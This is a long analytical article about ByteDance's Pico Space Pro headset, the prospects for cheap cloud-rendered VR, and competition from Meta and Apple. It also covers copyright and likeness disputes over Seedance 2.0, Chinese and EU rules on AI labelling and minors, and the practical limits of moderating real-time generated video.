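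### What a cheaper headset could leave out

In the strategy Bloomberg outlined, ByteDance's servers generate the virtual world, so the headset only has to track its wearer, receive the pictures, correct them for head movement and display them. The headset can then use a weaker processor and a smaller battery, so Pico could sell it for less and more people would buy one. Because even a basic headset could show the same worlds, buyers would care less about its chip and more about what they can do with it. Constantin concluded that competition would move to models, cloud capacity and distribution, which ByteDance already has.

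A cloud headset would still need screens, lenses, cameras and a chip fast enough to track the wearer's head and hands. But it could work with less memory, which has become expensive. Meta raised the prices of its Quest 3 and Quest 3S headsets in April 2026 to cover the higher cost of memory chips, according to IDC's *Augmented and Virtual Reality Headsets Market Insights* (2026). Servers need memory too, however, and ByteDance's investment budget grew this year partly because of the higher cost of memory.

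Pico might save more on the screens. If the reported model produces 720p video, it would supply fewer than 10 pixels per degree, while the ordinary LCD screens in a Quest 3 can show 25. A cheap headset would therefore show a generated world about as sharply as an expensive one, but films and text would look worse on it.

The buyer would also lose the games and apps that run on the headset itself, unless ByteDance streamed those as well. Renting servers with eight H100s per player would cancel out a $200 saving on the headset after about nine hours of play.

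Lower prices seem to matter to buyers. Counterpoint Research's *Global XR (AR & VR Headsets) Market Share* (2026) reports that VR shipments fell 18% in the second quarter of 2026 from a year earlier, and that Meta's price rise added pressure to an already cooling market. A price cut could plausibly help, but Pico has already tried selling a much cheaper headset than its current one.

### 264 grams on the head, 390 in the pocket

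The Space Pro is nearly the opposite of the headset in the argument. It lists at 15,999 yuan (about $2,400) with 256 GB of storage and 17,499 yuan with 512 GB. 智东西 reports that Pico describes it as made "regardless of cost".

Pico moved the chips, storage and battery into a separate unit that the wearer can keep in a pocket. This cuts the weight on the head to 264 grams, excluding the cable. The unit weighs another 390 grams, according to *Pico unveils the Space Pro* (Skarredghost, 2026). The wearer carries about 650 grams in total, which is still less than the current Apple Vision Pro weighs on the head.

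The unit contains two processors. A Qualcomm Snapdragon chip runs the apps and draws the pictures, while Luna, a Pico-designed chip, handles the data from 12 cameras and a depth sensor. Pico says Luna lets wearers see their surroundings through the cameras with a delay of about 10 milliseconds. A data centre couldn't do this job because its pictures would probably arrive about a tenth of a second late.

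The cable between the headset and the unit is also far better than an internet connection. Pico's press release, which 雷峰网 reprinted, gives its capacity as 100 gigabits per second. Both screens together show about 2.46 billion pixels a second, and the Space Pro uses 30 bits for the colour of each pixel. Without compression, that comes to

2.46 billion × 30 ≈ 74 billion bits per second

which fits through the cable. Home broadband carries a small fraction of that, so a cloud service has to compress its pictures heavily.

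The Space Pro can still show cloud worlds, and may do so very well. Reprojection, sharpening a small picture and working out the second eye's view can all happen on the wearer's side, and a strong processor does them better. TMTPost likewise argues that a generated world needs a headset that tracks movement quickly, can draw stereoscopic pictures itself and works together with ByteDance's servers.

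This is a problem for the cheap-headset argument, because the slower and blurrier the pictures from the cloud are, the more work the headset has to do to make them comfortable to watch. A cheap headset could do that work only once ByteDance's model is fast and sharp enough to need little correction.

### Will a cheaper one follow?

A company may sell an expensive flagship first and use what it learns to build cheaper models. Pico could reuse Luna and its new operating system, and chips usually get cheaper with time. But Pico hasn't announced a cheaper successor. The other version it launched in December is a business edition that costs at least 25,000 yuan (about $3,750), according to Hayden (2026) in *Pico's Vision Pro Competitor Launches Outside of China Next Year*.

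Pico also can't cut the price much by accepting less profit. TMTPost considers the introductory price of 13,499 yuan low for such hardware and thinks it leaves a thin margin, so a much cheaper model would need cheaper parts.

Apple's experience is discouraging. Reports had long suggested that Apple would follow the Vision Pro with a cheaper version. In July, *Component development for cheaper Apple Vision Pro reportedly scrapped* (Mendes, 2026) relayed a report from the Korean outlet The Elec that Samsung Display had stopped developing a component for it. Apple never confirmed that it was making such a headset, so the report suggests only that one supplier had given up on it.

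Li Xiaokai, the head of Pico, told reporters after the launch that the company was still working out how to reach a mass market. Pico is also looking at glasses, but Li thinks they can't yet provide immersive stories or a strong sense of space. 智东西 adds that ByteDance's AI glasses are still at an early research stage.

### Ten years and two million users

ByteDance bought Pico in 2021 and at first tried to gain users quickly, much as it would for an app. It spent money on advertising and content subsidies, but the headset market didn't grow as expected. Yang Zhenyuan, a ByteDance vice-president for technology, has said the company was also pursuing long-term research at the time. In late 2023 it gave up on quick sales and cut Pico back, but kept the core technical team.

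That team released the Pico 4 Ultra in August 2024 and then didn't release another headset for more than two years. In July 2026 Li, who had long led Pico's core products and optics, replaced its founder, Zhou Hongwei.

Pico says it has served 2 million individual users and 13,000 business customers over ten years with ten headset models, but it hasn't said how many still use one. Douyin has more than 500 times as many monthly users as Pico has had individual users in total. By the time of the cuts, ByteDance had put roughly 20 billion yuan into Pico, or about 10,000 yuan for each of those 2 million users, including those who bought a headset before ByteDance owned the company.

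Pico's earlier headsets are the best available test of whether cheap headsets sell. According to TMTPost, even the Space Pro's introductory price is more than three times the previous model's, so that model must have cost less than 4,500 yuan, or about $670. Pico was already selling a headset at a price similar to that of Meta's Quest 3, but it remained a small business.

IDC counted 548,000 VR and mixed-reality headsets shipped worldwide in the second quarter of 2026, down 23.3% from a year earlier, according to TMTPost. Almost all of them were mixed-reality headsets, which can also show the wearer's real surroundings. By IDC's count, ByteDance had 6.8% of that category, or about 35,000 Pico headsets, compared with about 465,000 from Meta and 13,000 from Apple. Pico's newest model was nearly two years old by then, so a new one at the same price might have sold better.

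Businesses are more promising customers. Li said that Pico's robotics work had grown about tenfold since 2025 and that it now works with more than 160 robotics companies. They use headsets to control robots remotely and to record movements for robots to learn from. Counterpoint Research expects this demand to grow and notes that businesses worry less about price than consumers do. Selling to robotics companies could keep Pico in business, but it wouldn't bring an audience for ByteDance's dramas and games.

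### Meta slows down and Apple nearly stops

Meta still dominates the market, with 89.6% of mixed-reality headsets, but it no longer plans to release new ones regularly and has not announced a new Quest. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors in October that Meta would ship new VR devices only when it had "major breakthroughs", according to Output Lag's *Meta Quest headset sales are down* (2026).

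Meta's next device, Meta VR Glasses, is due in spring 2027. *Meta VR Glasses Officially Announced, Shipping Spring 2027 For $1300* (Heaney, 2026) describes goggles that weigh about 100 grams because a separate unit, with the same Qualcomm chip as the Space Pro, does all the computing. Meta gave up a wide view to reduce the weight, which will make VR feel much less immersive than on a Quest.

| | Pico Space Pro | Meta Quest 3 | Meta VR Glasses | Apple Vision Pro |
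|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Price** | 15,999 yuan (about $2,400) | $600 | $1,300 | From $3,700 |
| **Weight on the head** | 264 g | About 515 g | About 100 g | About 750–800 g |
| **Main processor** | Separate unit | In the headset | Separate unit | In the headset |
| **Pixels per eye** | 3,840 × 3,552 | 2,064 × 2,208 | 2,412 × 2,288 | About 3,660 × 3,200 (estimate) |
| **Horizontal view** | 105° | 110° | 70° | Less than 105° |
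| **Availability** | China; other countries in 2027 | On sale | Spring 2027 | On sale |

The Chinese price includes value-added tax, while American prices leave out sales tax. Without the tax, the Space Pro would cost about $2,100. That is well below the Vision Pro's price, and Pico's screens are sharper, but it is still three and a half times the price of a Quest 3.

Both companies that moved the processor into a separate pocket-sized unit made a more expensive product than the Quest 3. They also chose better screens, so the separate unit isn't the only reason for the higher price. But neither Pico nor Meta is using its newest technology to make a cheap headset.

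Meta can still afford to outspend ByteDance. Reality Labs, its headset and glasses division, lost $4.13 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $443 million. Meta expects the division's loss to shrink to about $15 billion in 2027 (杨, 2026, *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元*). That is about five times what ByteDance had put into Pico by the 2023 cuts, although a growing part of Meta's money goes to glasses.

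Apple's retreat looks more serious. Its next headset may never ship, and it has scrapped four earlier designs, according to a report summarised in Quintet's *Apple’s Next Vision Headset on ‘Life Support,’ Says Report* (2026). The analyst Ming-Chi Kuo saw only two projects left in Apple's plans for headsets and glasses, both smart glasses (iClarified's *Apple Overhauls XR Roadmap, Focuses on Smart Glasses* (2026)). Apple has also cut about 100 jobs from the group that makes the Vision Pro, mostly in gaming and immersive video. Bloomberg's Mark Gurman later reported that the cuts also affected security, audio and software staff elsewhere in the company, according to Charlton's *Apple's Vision Pro Layoffs Were Broader Than First Reported* (2026).

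Apple has confirmed little of this, but the accounts are consistent with each other and with how insiders describe its new chief executive, John Ternus. According to MacTechNews' *Vision Pro unter Ternus*, they say he has long been sceptical of the Vision Pro.

### Avatars, photos and generated worlds

Meta and Apple have their own generative tools, but the best-known ones do less than ByteDance's reported model, Seedance Space, which would generate a whole film. In 2025 Meta gave people who build worlds for its Horizon platform AI tools that generate objects, textures and sounds. The same year, Apple added a feature to the Vision Pro that turns an ordinary photo into a scene with depth, so the viewer can lean and look around it a little.

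For the VR Glasses, Meta is concentrating on depicting people. A feature called Hologram will show the wearer to others as a lifelike moving figure, much as Apple's Personas do. At launch, other headset users will see this figure only from the front, but Meta plans to make it fully three-dimensional. Meta is also releasing new games that players control with their bare hands, and it plans to market the device for watching films, watching sports as if from courtside, and working. Pico is promoting many of the same uses.

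If headset hardware stopped mattering, Google might gain more than ByteDance. Google already sells access to Genie 4, owns huge data centres and YouTube, and makes the Android XR software that runs on Samsung's Galaxy XR headset. Genie 4's flat widescreen picture and long delay don't suit a headset yet, but Google is at least as well placed to fix that as ByteDance is to launch its own model.

Interchangeable headsets would also weaken ByteDance's reason for owning Pico. If any simple device could show ByteDance's worlds, the company could stream them to Quest owners and reach a much larger audience. It would need Pico mainly if Meta blocked this, or if the worlds worked properly only on a headset designed for them.

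### Is content really the problem?

Li argues that a lack of content holds headsets back more than discomfort or cost. This view suits Pico, whose new headset is expensive and comes with a tool for making content. But Li has a point about immersive films, which are expensive to produce. Few people own a headset, so studios can't earn their money back, and without films there is less reason to buy a headset. If ByteDance's tool cuts the cost of making these films to a fifteenth, as the company claims, a studio could break even with a much smaller audience. Apple's job cuts in immersive video suggest that even a very rich company had trouble justifying the expense.

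Meta is the strongest evidence against Li's view. It has paid for VR games for years and has a larger library than Pico, which has just over 900 games and apps, yet Quest sales are still falling. Perhaps headsets need stories for people who don't play games, which Pico is now offering.

Pico's progress on comfort is more certain. Skarredghost writes that today's headsets start to hurt after about 50 minutes. The testing company SGS certified that people can wear the Space Pro comfortably for two hours, and a 智东西 reporter who had also tried a Vision Pro found the Space Pro noticeably lighter. The battery lasts two to two and a half hours in typical use, so people may no longer have to end a session because of discomfort.

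The Space Pro improves on older Pico headsets in content and comfort but costs more than three times as much, so its sales won't show which obstacle matters most. Strong sales would rule out price as the main obstacle, but weak sales could mean either that people disliked the price or that they never wanted a headset.

Viewers' habits may be the hardest obstacle to overcome. People watch short dramas for about 13 minutes per visit, often in spare moments with a phone already in their hand. To watch the same drama on a Space Pro, they have to find the headset, put it on and shut out everyone else in the room. Li told reporters that Pico cares about whether buyers keep using the device as well as how many it sells. That concern is sensible, because people who put on a headset once to watch a generated film won't form a habit unless they have a reason to use it every day.

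Buyers increasingly prefer devices they can wear while doing something else. Companies shipped 3.547 million pairs of smart glasses and similar eyewear in the second quarter of 2026, according to IDC figures in TechNode's *Global smart eyewear shipments grow 35.3% in Q2* (2026). That is more than six times the number of headsets. Telecompaper's *Global XR headwear shipments to fall 12 percent in 2026* reported in June that the research firm Omdia expects headset shipments to keep falling in 2027 while glasses grow. Growth in glasses is not assured in China, though, where smart eyewear shipments had just declined for the first time.

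### Sold out, but of how many?

Pico has published no sales figures for the Space Pro, and Li gave reporters no sales target on the record. For the first five days, Pico offered the 256 GB version for 13,499 yuan, limited to 1,000 headsets a day. On 6 December 钛媒体 reported that the offer had ended and that Pico was taking a limited number of pre-orders at the list price. Pico had no headsets in stock because it was still increasing production, and it expected to deliver around 20 December.

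Running out could mean that demand was strong or that Pico had made very few. If it sold all 5,000 discounted headsets, it took in about 67 million yuan, or $10 million. It may have sold more, because the offer's daily limit didn't necessarily cover the 512 GB version, which had its own introductory price of 14,999 yuan (TechNode's *ByteDance’s PICO launches Space Pro headset with separate computing unit* (2026)). Even so, 5,000 is about a seventh of what Pico shipped in a weak quarter with old models, and the first buyers of an expensive headset are mostly enthusiasts. Sales in the spring, after the launch publicity has faded, will be a better measure of demand.

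Pico plans to start selling the Space Pro outside China in 2027, and Skarredghost expects the launch early that year. Pico hasn't named the countries or the prices. Hayden notes that Pico usually sells in much of Europe and in Asian countries such as Japan, South Korea and Singapore.

A US launch is less likely. *Pico Space Pro Appears To Receive FCC Certification Following Delay To Q4* (Luna, 2026) reports that a new Pico headset has the certification it needs for sale in the United States. That doesn't commit Pico to selling it there, and Pico doesn't normally sell its headsets in the country. If Pico stays out, ByteDance won't compete with Meta and Apple for headset buyers in their home market.

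Selling abroad would also make cloud worlds harder to offer, because ByteDance would need servers near the players in each region. Seedance Space films can be downloaded, so European buyers may get them well before they can enter a generated world.

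## Which copyright, likeness and content rules would apply?

China already regulates generated video and virtual scenes, so its rules would cover the reported model as well as Seedance Space. ByteDance has to label what its models generate, tell users to get consent before they edit somebody's face or voice, and check both users' requests and the results. Copyright is less settled. Hollywood's studios and ByteDance have agreed on safeguards but haven't publicly resolved whether ByteDance could train Seedance on the studios' films. Pico also hasn't explained how it licenses the films and film stars in Pico Story.

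### Spider-Man, Tom Cruise and Tim

ByteDance launched Seedance 2.0 in February 2026, and users soon shared clips of Spider-Man, Darth Vader and SpongeBob SquarePants, according to Ars Technica's *ByteDance backpedals after Seedance 2.0 turned Hollywood icons into AI “clip art”* (2026). On 12 February the Motion Picture Association (MPA, 2026), which represents the major Hollywood studios, accused the service of using American works without permission "on a massive scale" in a single day. Disney, Warner Bros. Discovery, Paramount Skydance, Netflix and Sony Pictures each sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter. The MPA sent its own on 20 February, its first to a major AI company, according to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026).

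The complaints also concerned real people. *MPA and ByteDance Introduce AI Guardrails to Protect Intellectual Property on TikTok* (Knapp, 2026) links the MPA's letter to a fake fight between Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA condemned the use of its members' voices and likenesses. In China, Tim of MediaStorm, who later presented the October demonstration, found that Seedance 2.0 could imitate his voice from only a photograph of his face. ByteDance then suspended the use of real people's pictures as references.

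In response to the studios, ByteDance said it respected intellectual property and was strengthening its safeguards against misuse by users. The MPA rejected the focus on users in a letter quoted by ArcaMax, arguing that ByteDance itself had trained the model on the studios' works without consent and released it without guardrails. A filter that stops users from generating Spider-Man doesn't change which films the model was trained on. In March two US senators called the promised safeguards a "delay tactic" and told ByteDance to shut the model down, according to the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Welch Call on ByteDance to Shut Down ‘Seedance 2.0’*.

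ByteDance kept the model running and released it abroad in stages. CapCut's *Unlocking New Creative Possibilities with Dreamina Seedance 2.0* (2026) dates the model's release to 28 March in Europe and 7 April in the United States. At first, users there couldn't make videos from pictures or footage containing real faces. ByteDance also added technology to block protected characters, and an invisible watermark that lets it recognise a clip even after someone has altered it or shared it elsewhere.

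On 17 August the MPA and ByteDance signed a memorandum of understanding on safeguards for Seedance and Seedream, ByteDance's image generator. Knapp notes that neither party shared specific details, so outsiders can't check whether ByteDance complies. The Next Web's *ByteDance signs a copyright pact with Hollywood’s MPA* argues that the agreement deals much more with what the models generate than with what ByteDance trained them on. The memorandum is not a licence, and there is no sign that ByteDance will pay the studios.

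Piracy Monitor's *Motion Picture Assn and Bytedance strike MOU for IP protection guidelines* (2026) names TikTok, its American joint venture, CapCut and Dreamina, "among others". Pico Story launched more than three months later. The studios would presumably expect the same safeguards for Seedance Space, since it builds on Seedance 2.5, but neither side has confirmed that the agreement covers it.

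### What the courts have decided so far

The studios chose to negotiate over Seedance, but ByteDance's American company is defending a lawsuit over training data for other video models. The YouTube creators Ted Entertainment, Matt Fisher and Golfholics sued in California on behalf of themselves and others in the same position, alleging that ByteDance scraped millions of YouTube videos. MediaPost's *ByteDance Must Face Suit Over Scraping* (2026) names MagicVideo, an earlier ByteDance video generator, as one of the models.

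ByteDance (2026) filed its last written argument for dismissal on 27 August, and Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to dismiss the case on 2 October. Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit* reports that she found it plausible that the creators had suffered harm and that ByteDance had bypassed at least some of YouTube's technical protections. At this stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and asks whether they would support a claim, so the ruling doesn't establish that ByteDance scraped anything. The case can now continue, and the creators can seek evidence about how ByteDance collected its video.

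The Next Web considered the prospects of a studio lawsuit against ByteDance uncertain because the company's headquarters are beyond easy reach of American courts. A case against MiniMax, another Chinese developer of video models, makes that obstacle look smaller. *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026), by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, reports that a US court accepted jurisdiction over companies based in Shanghai and Singapore and let the studios pursue claims about both training and output. The ruling came early in the case, and MiniMax may still win.

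The training dispute would also apply to a real-time model. If ByteDance distils a fast model from Seedance, the new model learns from Seedance's output, including anything that output draws from the studios' films. Courts have not yet settled how far a rights holder's claim extends to a model trained this way.

### A seat beside the film star

Placing a Pico Story user beside the stars of a classic film could require permission from the film's owner, the actors and anyone whose face the user adds. A studio that licenses its film may not have the right to license an actor's face for new scenes.

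李 reported a partnership with Volcano Ark in connection with copyright, but Volcano Ark belongs to ByteDance, so it isn't an outside rights holder. The partnership might mean that Pico Story can use material ByteDance has already cleared.

Pico may also have chosen films that are out of copyright. In China, copyright in a film lasts until the end of the fiftieth year after its first publication, so films published in 1975 or earlier are now out of copyright there. *King of Comedy*, the film reworked in the October demonstration, came out in 1999 and stays in copyright until the end of 2049. Even in older films, the stars' likenesses can still be a problem, because China's Civil Code lets close relatives take action over the misuse of a dead person's likeness.

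If users can upload their own films, Pico would have to identify them, as video platforms do to find pirated copies. Changing a famous film is also sensitive in China for reasons other than copyright. In December 2024, the broadcasting regulator told short-video platforms to remove AI videos that distort classic films and series.

Pico's launch catalogue has a stronger legal position than user-made content because Pico worked with Three-Body Universe, BBC Studios and short-drama creators. Lignel describes the video that Pico adds each day as officially supervised. None of these arrangements gives users permission to generate a new *Three-Body* scene from a prompt and publish it.

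CapCut's early ban on real faces also can't apply unchanged to a feature that puts the user in a film. Pico could check that the face belongs to the account holder, for instance by asking for a live selfie, but that wouldn't cover the likeness of an actor shown beside the user.

### Labels, consent and children

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, which took effect on 1 September 2025, set separate rules for videos and virtual scenes. A video needs a visible label on its opening frame and another near the player. A virtual scene needs a visible label on its opening picture, and the provider may repeat it later in the scene. Providers must also put a hidden label in the file's metadata.

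In the haunted-house stream, the host would see the label when the house first appears, but a viewer who joined an hour later would not. Douyin would therefore need to keep a label beside the video. If ByteDance streams a world to a headset and never saves it, there is no file to hold the hidden label. A watermark in the picture itself would survive if the wearer recorded the session.

China's Civil Code, in force since 1 January 2021, forbids making or publishing a person's likeness without consent, with some exceptions, and gives voices similar protection. The Provisions on Deep Synthesis, in force since 10 January 2023, apply to services that generate or alter media with AI. A provider that lets users edit faces or voices must prompt them to inform the person whose face or voice is being edited and get that person's separate consent. A pop-up message could satisfy the duty to prompt, but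 ByteDance still wouldn't know whether the person had consented.

Characters that talk to the user may fall under another set of rules. In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft measures for AI services that imitate a human personality and interact with users emotionally. That description fits a heroine who remembers the viewer for dozens of episodes much better than it fits a ghost behind a door. The draft would make providers tell users that they are talking to an AI, remind them to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and get a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to a child. The binding version may set different limits.

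The rules for children depend largely on whether the authorities regard a generated world as a game. Since 1 September 2021, companies have been allowed to let under-18s play online games only between 8 and 9 p.m. on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. Games also need official approval before release. A regulator can examine a conventional game's scenes and script in advance, but most of a generated world doesn't exist until someone plays it. ByteDance might have to submit the rules, characters and filters instead.

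Since 1 June 2021, the revised Law on the Protection of Minors has barred under-16s from opening accounts as live-stream hosts and required 16- and 17-year-olds to have a guardian's consent. In May 2022 regulators also told platforms to stop minors from sending paid gifts to hosts. If Douyin sold changes to the haunted house as gifts, it would have to keep minors from buying them.

European rules would apply if Pico sells the Space Pro in Europe in 2027. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required newly launched systems that generate video to mark their output in a form that software can detect. Anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose it, though in an obviously fictional work the notice need not interfere with viewing. Film copyright also lasts longer in Europe than in China, ending 70 years after the last of the director, writers and composer dies. A classic film that Pico can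 use freely in China may therefore need a licence in Germany.

### Checking a picture that doesn't exist yet

ByteDance can check all of an ordinary generated clip before anyone watches it, and CapCut says it does this for its generative features. A real-time world can't be checked in full beforehand, because the next second of video depends on what the user does. The deep synthesis provisions require providers to review both users' input and the results, but don't specify that the review must happen before users see the results.

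Checking requests is the fastest method. Users already expect a short wait after typing a request, so they would hardly notice a filter that takes a fifth of a second. But the filter can miss a request for Spider-Man that only describes a hero in a red and blue suit with a spider on his chest. Several harmless requests can also add up to a forbidden scene, and hand gestures, such as a push, contain no words to filter.

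ByteDance could instead check the video frames. If software examined one frame a second from a stream running at 20 frames a second, it would have a one-in-four chance of catching an image that lasts a quarter of a second. If the image stayed on screen, the next check would come half a second later on average. If the analysis took another fifth of a second, the wearer would have seen an average of 14 bad frames by the time it finished. Single frames also reveal nothing about an imitated voice, and little about an obscene gesture that unfolds over time.

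Checking every frame before display would close most of these gaps, but it takes time. If the filter takes 10 milliseconds and shares a chip with the model, only 40 of the 50 milliseconds per frame remain for generation. Running the filter on a second chip would leave all 50 milliseconds for generation, but each frame would still arrive 10 milliseconds later, and the service would cost more.

False alarms would also be a problem. An hour of video at 20 frames a second contains 72,000 frames, so a filter that wrongly blocked one frame in 100,000 would interrupt each player about three times in four hours. With 10,000 people playing at once, there would be 7,200 mistaken interruptions an hour, far too many for human moderators to review. Requiring several suspicious frames in a row would reduce the number but let short violations through.

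A broadcast delay gives moderators more frames to check. A five-second delay provides 100, enough for software to follow a movement and perhaps for a person to make a quick decision. China's live-streaming rules, in force since 1 December 2016, already require platforms to be able to cut off a stream immediately and to keep its content for 60 days. But the delay doesn't protect the host, and it is impractical for a person alone in a headset, who can't wait five seconds after every turn of the head.

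For solo players, ByteDance could do more of the checking before the session starts. In a hybrid game, it could approve the characters and objects in advance and let the conventional program reject anything else. The video model could still draw an approved character with Tom Cruise's face, so ByteDance would have to keep checking the images. Players would also lose some of the freedom that made the October demonstration appealing.
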